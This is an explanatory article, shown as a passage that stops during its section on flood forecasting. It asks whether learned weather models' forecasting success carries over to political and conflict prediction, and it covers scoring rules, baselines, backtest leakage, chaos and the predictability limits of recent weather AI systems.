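# Does machine forecasting skill in weather and other physical domains carry over to social and political prediction?

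## What forecasting skill is, and three ways it could carry over

Forecasting means saying in advance how likely an event is or how large a quantity will be. In meteorology, physics-based models, which solve the equations of motion and heat for the atmosphere, now compete with learned weather models, which are neural networks trained on records of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state. Machine forecasts of elections, wars and interest rates usually come from language-model forecasters, which are systems built on large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) that give probabilities for questions about future events. Learned weather models and language-model forecasters have little in common except that people call both AI and both produce forecasts that someone can later check.

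It matters whether success at forecasting storms is evidence of skill at forecasting elections or wars, because governments may act on the answer. *Can Deep Learning Predict War, and Should It?*, an article from the United Nations Regional Information Centre (UNRIC), raises the possibility that states with better predictions of conflict would use them to exploit a coming war instead of preventing it. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) warn that people tend to trust a precise-looking probability more than its reliability warrants, and that a confident forecast can lead to concrete policy decisions.

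People have long inferred from success in physical prediction that social prediction will follow. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) describes the reasoning behind this: science learned to predict planets and then made real gains with the weather, a less orderly system, so it seems "only natural to suspect" that economies and societies come next. More recently, *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a planet-wide prediction system, treats meteorology as the first confirmation that "every domain will have its own foundation model" (a foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then put to many uses). *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues instead that projecting the past forward can work for data under physical laws, but yields a true prediction for social data only if the future is exactly as the past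 was. "Exactly" is too strong, since insurers rely on one year's car accidents roughly resembling the next year's, but the worry that social rules shift is still serious.

### Three claims that sound alike

"AI can predict the weather, so it can predict politics" could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Forecasting skill could carry over through network transfer, where the same trained network works in the new domain. This is close to hopeless for a learned weather model, because the network takes in things like temperature and wind on a grid and has no input for a poll or a treaty. It is more plausible for time-series foundation models, which train on numerical series from many fields and accept any sequence of numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people apply these models to new series without changing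 the network's weights.

Skill could also carry over through the training method. Researchers would collect a long record of wars, as others did for weather, and train a new network to predict each next step. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tries this. Earlier researchers mostly turned conflict data into hand-made inputs suggested by theory. The paper argues that such inputs may capture only a fraction of the signal in past violence, so a network should learn the patterns itself. *Save 2050* gives each domain its own model, so its hope is also that the method transfers. Success with weather supports this hope, but it is evidence from one domain with an unusually good record.

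The remaining claim is that forecasting skill is general, so a system that answers one kind of question well will tend to answer other kinds well. Only a system that accepts any question can be tested on this, in practice a language-model forecaster or a person, so weather networks provide almost no evidence about it. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) takes the fact that IQ hardly predicts forecasting ability at the extremes as a sign that near-term geopolitical forecasting is a specific skill. This is weak evidence, because people with very high IQs differ little in IQ, so a weak correlation among them would be expected either way, and IQ is not the same as skill at forecasting another subject. For machines, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence as of mid-2025 that good scores on forecasting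 benchmarks generalise. It contrasts this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that includes a great many dog breeds but still taught networks visual features useful for other tasks.

The objection about shifting social rules applies most strongly to network and method transfer, because both depend on past data. A language-model forecaster with access to current news can at least detect that the rules have changed, though its forecast of what follows may still be wrong.

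### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

All of these claims need a measure. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) treats as no better than random.

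The score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing something other than what they believed because it would score better. Squaring the error does the job. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

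q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on p, and it vanishes when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest probability. Statisticians call such a score proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general condition that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The term q(1 − q) is the error that remains for someone who knows the exact probability. It peaks at 0.25 for an even chance and shrinks towards zero for events that are very rare or nearly certain.

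Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely, about a fifth occur. Calibration is only part of good forecasting. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a given cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast is useless. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% predictions came true instead of one in ten, but her forecast is more useful. It also has a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

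A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows where the second forecaster's advantage comes from. The score equals reliability (the calibration error) minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't) plus uncertainty (b(1 − b), where b is the overall rate of yes outcomes). Her score is 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099. Her resolution lowers it by nearly four times as much as her calibration error raises it.

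### Skill against a baseline

The forecast verification guide of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) distinguishes accuracy, the agreement between forecast and outcome, from skill, the improvement over a simple reference forecast, or baseline. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, an example from the guide, is accurate but worth very little. Meteorologists mostly use climatology (the long-run average) or persistence (no change from the latest observation) as the baseline. For political questions, the baseline can be the base rate, meaning the share of similar questions that resolve yes, or persistence, which is hard to beat if the question is whether the prime minister will still be in office next week. Where people bet on the event, the market price can also be the baseline. A system that repeats the market price may have good skill against the base rate, but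 it has none against the market.

The skill score puts the improvement on a common scale:

Skill score = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative score. In an example from Brier's original paper, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. (Brier counted the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, double today's, but the ratio is the same.) The 30% baseline uses the observed frequency of rain, which nobody knew beforehand. A climatological guess of 20% would have scored 0.44, and the forecaster would have looked slightly better against it. Li and colleagues use the rate observed in their questions, which is the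 hardest constant baseline to beat.

Raw Brier scores from different domains can't be compared directly, because the baseline's error may differ between them. Skill accounts for this by measuring the share of the baseline's error that a system removes. If 10% of a set of questions resolve yes, always answering 10% gives a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so a system that scores 0.08 has a skill of only about 0.11. If half the questions resolve yes, always answering 50% gives 0.25, so a system that scores 0.16 has a skill of 0.36. The second system's skill is about three times as high, even though its raw score is twice as bad.

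The Brier Index, a rescaling common in work on language-model forecasters, has the same problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines it as 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score). Higher is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Someone who answers 10% to every question in the set with few yes outcomes scores 70 with no skill. The paper also uses an adjusted version that subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, based on how all the competing methods did on it. That helps when many forecasters answer overlapping questions, but nobody has a common set of forecasters for global weather and party politics.

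Averaging over mixed questions hides the problem further. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin-flips and half concern rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and guesses on the coin-flips has an average error of about 0.125. A forecaster who cannot tell which rare events will happen, but cuts the coin-flip error from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better average of about 0.1. The first forecaster might still be more useful to a government worried about coups.

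Scores called "skill scores" can use different baselines, so equal scores may not mean equal skill. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast replayed world events, uses a "Brier skill score" that gives abstaining a score of zero. Giving 55% to the team that won the Super Bowl, 25% to one rival and 10% to another earns 0.725 there. A weather forecaster's 0.725 would mean removing nearly three quarters of climatology's error.

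Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, makes two deeper objections. One is that a perfect 1 is often out of reach, because nobody can observe the starting state exactly and small errors grow. The same limit applies to yes-or-no questions. Suppose half of a set of events have a true chance of 60%, given everything anyone could know today, and the other half 40%. A forecaster who knows these odds exactly scores 0.24 against a baseline of 0.25, for a skill of 0.04, and no one can do better. If the knowable chances are 95% and 5%, the ceiling is 0.81. So a low skill score in politics could come from a poor forecaster or a hard subject, and the score alone can't show which, because in practice nobody knows the ceiling.

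Wheatcroft's other objection is that skill scores are biased in small samples. In his simplest case, two equally good forecasters predict a quantity N times. The expected skill of one over the other should be zero, but it is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.02 for a hundred. He prefers to report the difference between the two scores, which is unbiased. That is sensible within one domain, but a difference of 0.01 is a larger improvement on a baseline score of 0.09 than on one of 0.25. Skill scores are therefore still better for comparing domains, provided the number of cases is reported with them.

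### Forecasts of a quantity

Much of what weather models predict is an amount, such as degrees or millimetres of rain. The forecast is then a whole probability distribution, and the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be x or less, y is the value that occurred, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. At a threshold of 12 degrees, for example, F(x) is the forecast probability that it will be 12 degrees or colder. The score takes the squared error of that probability, as the Brier score does, and adds up the squared errors over every possible threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the Brier score integrated over the whole real line.

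A forecast of 10 or 14 degrees with equal chances, on a day that turns out at 12, has a CRPS of 1 degree. A forecast of exactly 10 degrees has a CRPS of 2 degrees, which is its absolute error. CRPS is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so a CRPS in degrees can't be compared directly with one in battle deaths. Here too, the solution is to divide each by a baseline's error. CRPS is proper, like the Brier score. Even with unlimited data, different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, so a ranking is always relative to the score used.

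### Horizon and leakage

Xu and colleagues express a forecast as a probability that depends on an information set, which is everything available before the forecast is made. The forecast is scored once the outcome is known. The time between forecast and event is the forecast horizon. Lu's questions closed an average of 38 days after the forecast. A skill score is hard to interpret without its horizon, because forecasting tomorrow's weather is very different from forecasting next month's.

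Leakage is information from after the forecast date reaching the model during training or testing. Researchers can avoid it by asking about events that have not happened yet and waiting for the outcomes. Because waiting is slow, they often run backtests instead, restricting the system to what was known at some past date and asking about events since then. Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In parametric leakage, the outcome is already in the model's weights because the training text included it. In feature leakage, it comes in with the inputs. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 and got prominent pages on the city's Institute of Virology, presumably because the search engine's ranking of old pages reflects what became important after the pandemic began.

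A subtler kind of leakage doesn't require a stray document. Suppose a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A system tested on this question in 2025 can infer from the date that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a yes could not yet be on record. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used backtest had resolved early in this way and required no forecasting.

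A weather network's training data can stop at a certain year. Language models learn from text that discusses public events up to a cutoff date, which developers give only approximately, so backtests of political forecasting deserve more suspicion than backtests of weather forecasting.

### Long records and single events

Lu divides forecasting into two types. One, which she illustrates with the weather, fits a machine-learning model to plentiful, recurring data that is representative of a future without large disturbances. The other, called judgmental forecasting, relies on a few data points and rules of thumb, as when a person predicts whether two governments will sign a treaty by June. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) treats the two as complementary and describes a platform that shows human forecasters a statistical model's prediction and lets them decide how much weight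 to give it.

The competitors differ too. Weather models and other forecasters of numbers compete mainly with other programs, while language models and other forecasters of events compete with people and betting markets. "As good as the best" is therefore a comparison with different competitors in each case.

Physical subjects often have long records and social ones often involve single events, but there are exceptions to both. In the question set Paleka and colleagues examined from ForecastBench, a running test of language-model forecasters, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and followed fixed templates about whether violence in some region would increase. Those are political questions with a long numerical record behind them. Earthquakes above magnitude 9.3 are physical events, but very few happen in a century. Someone who compares a weather score with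 a politics score may therefore be comparing a subject with many past cases to one with hardly any.

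## How learned weather models forecast

A learned weather model is trained to predict the weather a short time ahead, and it forecasts further ahead by repeating that step. The method is simple enough that researchers in other fields could copy it if they had a suitable record of the past. But the weather record is unusual because physics-based models helped produce it.

### The atmosphere as numbers on a grid

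A forecast starts from a description of the whole atmosphere at one moment. The small version of GraphCast, a model Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a grid with points one degree of latitude or longitude apart. At each of 13 pressure levels, which correspond roughly to altitudes, it has temperature, humidity, wind in three directions, and geopotential (roughly, the height at which the air pressure falls to that level). At the surface it has pressure, temperature, two wind components and the last six hours' rain (Vonich and Hakim, 2025, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*). That makes 83 numbers at each of about 65,000 points, or about 5.4 million in total.

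Nobody measures most of these numbers directly. Stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites take many millions of readings a day, but at irregular places and times. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024) describes data assimilation, the process that turns these readings into a best estimate on a regular grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the field's usual benchmark, combines the readings with a short forecast from its physics-based model, as its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. If the forecast gives 10 degrees for some place and a thermometer there reads 12, the best estimate is 11 when both are equally reliable, and closer to 12 when the thermometer is more reliable. Where there is no thermometer, the estimate relies on the forecast, which carries information over from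 places with better coverage. Meteorologists call the finished grid the analysis.

A reanalysis applies the same process to the past. For ERA5, the reanalysis behind nearly all learned weather models, ECMWF ran one version of its assimilation system over decades of archived observations. The resulting dataset is part measurement and part model output, with a full set of values for every hour at points about 31 km apart, including stretches of ocean where nobody took a reading. ERA5's successor, ERA6, will cover more than 75 years, and the first portion, from 2007 onwards, should appear towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

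### One step, repeated

GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the second. The difference between the two states indicates how the atmosphere is changing. Training adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared error between its prediction and the ERA5 state for that time, weighted by altitude and by the area each grid point represents. The training data cover 1979 to 2015, or about 54,000 six-hourly states.

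To forecast further ahead, the model treats its own output as if it were the observed weather and takes another step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and a fifteen-day forecast takes 60. Any error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

A physics-based model also moves forward in steps, but it computes each one from its equations and uses approximate formulas for things too small for its grid, such as individual clouds. A learned model has no such equations and takes much less time and energy to run. When ECMWF (2025) put its learned ensemble into daily use, it reported that the ensemble ran more than ten times as fast as its physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy.

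Four decades of records are enough to train a learned weather model, which was not obvious in advance. An older data-driven method, analogue forecasting, searched the archive for a past state close to today's and assumed that the weather would unfold in the same way. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that this would need 10³⁰ years of records. They give several reasons why neural networks need so much less. A network fits a smooth rule to all the data instead of looking up the nearest match. It can also learn from similar events in other regions, so a storm over the Pacific improves its forecasts of storms over the Atlantic. Weather therefore supplies far more comparable cases than the number of years suggests, because the same physics applies everywhere. It is much less clear how much an election in Peru helps to predict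 one in Poland.

### Why squared error blurs, and how ensembles fix it

The first learned models had a flaw because they were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 30 metres per second to the town it hits and leaving 10 in the other. A model that forecasts a hit on one town is exactly right half the time and off by 20 in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A model that forecasts 20 for both towns is always off by 10, so its average squared error is 100. Training therefore favours a forecast of moderate wind in both towns, even though that outcome cannot happen.

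Forecast maps therefore get smoother as the future gets less certain. This is also a problem for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose differences show how uncertain the outcome is. Physics-based centres have run ensembles since 1992 by starting their model from slightly different states. Lang and Magnusson (2025) point out in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that if a learned model smooths every forecast in an ensemble, the forecasts come out too alike and the resulting probabilities are unreliable.

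Developers have found two ways around this. One is diffusion, the method behind many image generators and Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast. Developers add random noise to real weather states and train a network to remove it, given the weather just before. To forecast, the system starts with pure noise and gradually refines it into a plausible next state. Starting with different noise gives a different plausible state, so in the two-town example, some forecasts would put the storm in one town and some in the other. The drawback is that each forecast step requires running the network many times.

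The other way is to train directly on CRPS, the score for forecasts of a quantity. For an ensemble it can be written as

CRPS = (average distance of members from the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between members)

The second term lowers the score when members differ. For one of the two towns, an ensemble whose members all forecast 20 has a CRPS of 10. An ensemble with half its members at 30 and half at 10 has a CRPS of 10 − 5 = 5, so training favours the realistic forecast. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) uses this method for its ensemble, AIFS ENS. The network receives random noise in its middle layers, and in training it produces two members at a time, enough to estimate both terms. Each member then needs only one run of the network per step. Lang and Magnusson report that this approach was more accurate than diffusion in tests and needed less computation, and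 that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted it.

The training score usually looks at each place and variable separately. If half the members of an ensemble have a storm hitting both of two towns and half have it hitting neither, the ensemble gets the same score as one in which half the members have it hitting only the first town and half only the second. In practice, the forecast maps are mostly consistent from place to place, as Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) find for Google's latest model in *WeatherNext 3*. A likely reason is that a small set of random numbers perturbs the whole network at once, so the forecasts for all places shift together.

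### How good the forecasts are

Learned models overtook the best physics-based forecasts on many measures within about two years. GraphCast and its contemporaries matched or beat single physics-based forecasts in 2023. Price and colleagues then compared GenCast with ECMWF's full ensemble and reported in *Nature* that it scored better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, each a combination of variable, altitude and lead time. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that by July 2025 NVIDIA's model also beat the ensemble and nearly matched GenCast. Counting targets is a crude way to measure progress, because a 1% improvement counts as much as a 20% one and neighbouring targets tend to be won together, but GenCast's margin was large enough to leave little doubt that it was ahead.

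Weather services now run such models every day, which gives stronger evidence than these tests on past years. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from AIFS Single, which gives one forecast at a time, on 25 February 2025. The 51-member AIFS ENS followed on 1 July 2025, alongside the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). In ECMWF's annual evaluation, *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS had lower errors than the IFS for most variables, typically by 5–15% in the medium range (up to about fifteen days). For rain the gain was about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also placed tropical cyclones more accurately but made them too weak, so its errors in storm strength were larger than those of the IFS.

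Learned models are beating the physics-based model even as it improves, and they rely on it for their data. An upgrade in November 2024 gave the physics-based model's ensemble the largest gain in upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011.

The evidence on wind near the ground conflicts. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared the two ECMWF ensembles with wind speeds measured at 9,246 stations worldwide, using forecasts from July to November 2025 and scoring those from mid-September on. The physics-based ensemble was better at every lead time from one to fifteen days, with AIFS about 4% worse on CRPS. The physics-based ensemble was also better for wind measured at stations in ECMWF's own tests over the year to March 2025. But ECMWF's advisory committee, in remarks that Haiden and Chevallier reprint, said AIFS was better for wind, especially over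 Europe and in flat terrain. Kocsis and Baran suggest that resolution partly explains their result, since the physics-based grid had a spacing of about 9 km and the AIFS grid about 30 km. A coarse grid should matter least over flat land, so the findings may be compatible, but five months of data on one variable aren't enough to tell.

In the same study, both raw ensembles did worse than climatology, here a baseline made of each station's 50 most recent wind measurements. The forecasts apply to the nearest grid point, which may be kilometres from the station and at a different height, and each ensemble's range of forecasts was too narrow. Kocsis and Baran then applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to the previous 60 days of forecasts and measurements. The corrected forecasts from both systems clearly beat climatology up to day 11. The gap between the two systems shrank, and with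 the better of two correction methods the physics-based system's lead was significant only up to day 4 and at day 15. For a wind farm, correcting the forecasts therefore mattered more than the choice of model.

ECMWF upgraded both its learned and physics-based systems on 12 May 2026. The learned system began forecasting ocean waves and snow cover, and ECMWF (2026) reports that its single-forecast version beat the upgraded physics-based model on both. *AICON* (2026) describes another global learned model in operational use. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the open release of a cyclone model that can give an extra day of warning.

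Google's WeatherNext 3 is probably the strongest system of late 2026. Google launched it on 3 September for use in Search, Maps and other products (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). Every hour it produces a new set of 64 forecasts out to fifteen days, while global models traditionally run every six hours. Rasp and colleagues compared it with the upgraded AIFS ensemble on live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3's CRPS for conditions above the surface was about 10% better on average in the first week. The researchers estimated that it gained about six hours of lead time over Google's previous model, which was little more than a year old. Weather forecasting has traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, so this is roughly double that pace.

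The developers ran that comparison themselves, over only six weeks, and they warn against reading much into the smaller differences. They also scored each system mainly against an analysis from its own starting data, which is a less direct test than scoring against instruments. When measured against instruments at weather stations kept out of its training, WeatherNext 3's short-range temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 40% lower than those of the physics-based ensemble. However, the model contains a component trained on station measurements, and the physics-based forecasts got only a simple adjustment for altitude. The wind study suggests that a proper statistical correction would close part of that gap.

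### Why better data buys so little time

Weather forecasts get worse with lead time because the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small differences in its state grow into large ones. Suppose errors double every 1.5 days. A forecast starts with a temperature error of half a degree, and it stops being useful when the error reaches 8 degrees. That takes four doublings, or six days. If better satellites halve the starting error to a quarter of a degree, the forecast lasts for five doublings, or seven and a half days. Halving the error has bought only 1.5 more days. In general,

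useful range = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Doubling the forecast range from six days to twelve would require cutting the starting error to 1/32 of a degree, one-sixteenth of its original size.

In this simple picture, there is no absolute limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, because more accurate measurements could extend them indefinitely. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit, which is the strict meaning of the butterfly effect. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones, so measuring finer detail adds less and less forecast time. If the first halving of measurement error adds 1.5 days, the next 0.75, the next 0.375, and so on, the total gain never reaches three days, however good the instruments.

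Vonich and Hakim trace the familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Later studies with better models put the limit slightly higher. One found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Others found that errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Ensemble averages keep some skill for up to about 23 days. Meteorologists therefore have at least a rough estimate of the limit of forecast skill, while nobody has one for elections.

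Beyond two weeks, forecasters mostly predict shifts in the odds, such as a higher chance of a milder week than usual. ECMWF has begun making experimental forecasts at this range with a learned model, and Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, reports that it matches the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth. The model forecasts in 24-hour steps, so it needs only about 40 of them, which limits the build-up of error. Much of the skill at this range comes from large patterns that occur only a few times a year, such as sudden warmings high above the poles. One year of forecasts contains too few of these for a fair test, so the developers kept five years, 2007 to 2011, out of training for testing.

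### Learned models miss the butterfly

If learned models had picked up the real behaviour of the atmosphere, tiny differences in their starting states should grow very rapidly. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that this did not happen in Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2026 they found the same in models with different designs, including GenCast. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues repeated the test with their own networks, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in a physics-based model, but slowly in the learned models and at the same rate whatever their size. The learned models are still chaotic, but in a milder way, since halving the initial error always extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

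Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the models' lack of a butterfly effect to their training data. ERA5 has no values for anything much smaller than its grid spacing, and time steps of 6 or 24 hours skip the fastest changes. The networks therefore learn how small features affect large ones on average, but not the rapid error growth that small features cause. They argue that this omission also explains much of the models' surprising accuracy.

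A test of this idea used a toy system of equations with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small features. Twelve networks of identical design were trained on data that varied in completeness. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the complete data showed explosive error growth and forecast the slow variables about seven times worse.

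Pangu-Weather allows a check on real weather, because it has four separately trained networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, by a standard measure of how well the predicted pattern of highs and lows matches the real one. With 1-hour steps, error growth looked much more like that of a physics-based model, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, adds some error at each, and generates small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains. But in the toy system, networks without the fast variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest steps, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

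Another experiment shows how much the atmosphere a network learns can differ from the real one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Physics makes this practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and reversing them makes tiny errors grow rapidly. The backward network still stayed accurate for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart.

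None of this makes the forecasts worse for someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast, but it does mean that forecasting skill isn't proof that a model represents the process faithfully, even in a domain where the laws are known. Forecasters who want to know how predictable the weather is, as well as what it will do, still have reason to prefer physics-based models.

### Starting states chosen with hindsight

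Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test whether the two-week limit is real. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could work backwards through it to calculate how each input number affects the error many days later. They ran a forecast, compared it with what happened according to ERA5, slightly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020.

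The adjusted starting states cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. Most of the runs used the actual weather of the first 14 days to choose the starting state, and their advantage lasted until about day 30. A smaller set of 61 runs used 32 days of actual weather and more precise arithmetic, and those forecasts had some skill up to day 33.

These forecasts could not have been made in advance, because choosing the starting state this way requires already knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting states exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open question. The 30 days can also be interpreted more modestly. A run fitted to the first 14 days has a fairly small error on day 14 and loses its advantage over the next two weeks or so, which is roughly how long a good forecast made on day 14 would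 be expected to last.

The bigger doubt is whether the adjustments corrected errors in ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere or compensated for errors in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, at day four. If the adjustments had mostly corrected ERA5, Pangu-Weather should have benefited nearly as much as GraphCast, so much of the gain must have come from offsetting GraphCast's own faults.

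Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), tries to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. They first made small adjustments to the network's weights instead of the starting state, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount, so a better fit alone doesn't show which was at fault. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast improved about as much as before, and the gap between the two models' average error reductions fell from 64% to 10%. The remaining changes to the starting state are more plausibly real corrections to the analysis, since they improve forecasts from two separately trained models, although both models were trained on ERA5 and may share its faults.

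Political forecasters face a similar ambiguity. A model fitted to past elections can match them closely either because it has found what influences voters or because its flexible parts have compensated for its errors. Meteorologists can at least run several independent models thousands of times from the same starting state.

### What the models inherit

Learned weather models depend on physics-based assimilation systems for both their training data and the starting state of each new forecast. ECMWF says this about its own learned ensemble. The models replace the part of a physics-based forecast that steps the atmosphere forward in time, and they do it better on many measures.

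Relying on analyses has drawbacks. Rasp and colleagues note that analyses have known biases, particularly for rain and surface temperature, and that a model trained only on analyses inherits them. The newest available analysis is also always between six and twelve hours old, because ECMWF produces one every six hours and publishes it hours later. And when ECMWF changes its physics-based system, the learned models' input changes too. Before WeatherNext 3 went live, its developers trained it on data up to the end of June 2026, including experimental data from the new version of ECMWF's system, to cover as much of the upgraded system's output as possible.

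WeatherNext 3 still needs the analysis but depends on it less, because it also takes in satellite images directly. These are only about an hour old, which lets it issue new forecasts every hour. ECMWF's first model to leave out the analysis altogether, described in *GraphDOP* (2024), was trained on observations alone and had useful skill up to five days ahead. In November 2026, ECMWF described a prototype that forecasts this way from live data. It reads the last 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks to build its own picture of the atmosphere, and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest readings. So far it uses only some of the available instruments. If forecasts of this kind become as good as those that start from an analysis, the argument that learned models need physics will be much weaker, though the physics-based model will still have shown that the task was possible.

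Learned weather models also depend on the conditions of the period they were trained on. Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update* on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, describes a comparison of learned atmosphere models that did well on the short-term forecasts they were built for. When researchers used the models to predict what would happen if all the oceans were warmer, the results varied widely and were mostly unreliable. He argues that the networks learn correlations and not physics. For example, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network may keep predicting the present temperature when a sudden change in the ocean should warm the air. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are less categorical, since other tests show that the networks do learn some atmospheric dynamics. On either view, a model can be excellent within the range of its training data and poor outside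 it, a problem that also arises with record-breaking weather.

The reanalysis is the hardest part of the method to reproduce for politics. Meteorologists could use physics to estimate what the air was doing in 1985 over parts of the ocean with no observations, so the networks had a complete historical record to learn from. No model of politics is good enough to fill in similar gaps in the political record, such as what a cabinet privately intended.

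## The same method applied to floods, earthquakes, wars and individual lives

Researchers have applied the training method behind learned weather models to rivers, aftershocks, armed conflicts and the lives of individual children. It has worked well for rivers and much less well for earthquakes, so its success does not depend only on whether the subject is physical or social.

### River floods

Google's flood forecasts are the clearest success for the method outside weather. Hydrologists normally tune a model to each river using years of gauge measurements, but only a few percent of the world's watersheds have a gauge, and poorer countries tend to have the shortest public records. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, trained a single network on a total of 152,259 years of data from 5,680 gauged rivers, then tested it on rivers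 and years left out of training.

The network's inputs are a year of past weather over the land that drains into a river, a seven-day weather forecast, and fixed facts about the terrain. It uses these to predict the river's flow today and on each of the next seven days. It doesn't use measurements of the river, so it can run on rivers without a gauge.

The baseline was the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a physics-based system that ECMWF runs. Nearing and colleagues compared the two on floods of a given rarity, such as a two-year flood, which a river exceeds once every two years on average. Their score, F1, combines the share of flood warnings that prove right with the share of floods that had a warning. If both shares are 40%, F1 is 0.40.

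For two-year floods, the network scored better than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison, because it was scored partly on rivers and years that its developers had used to tune it.

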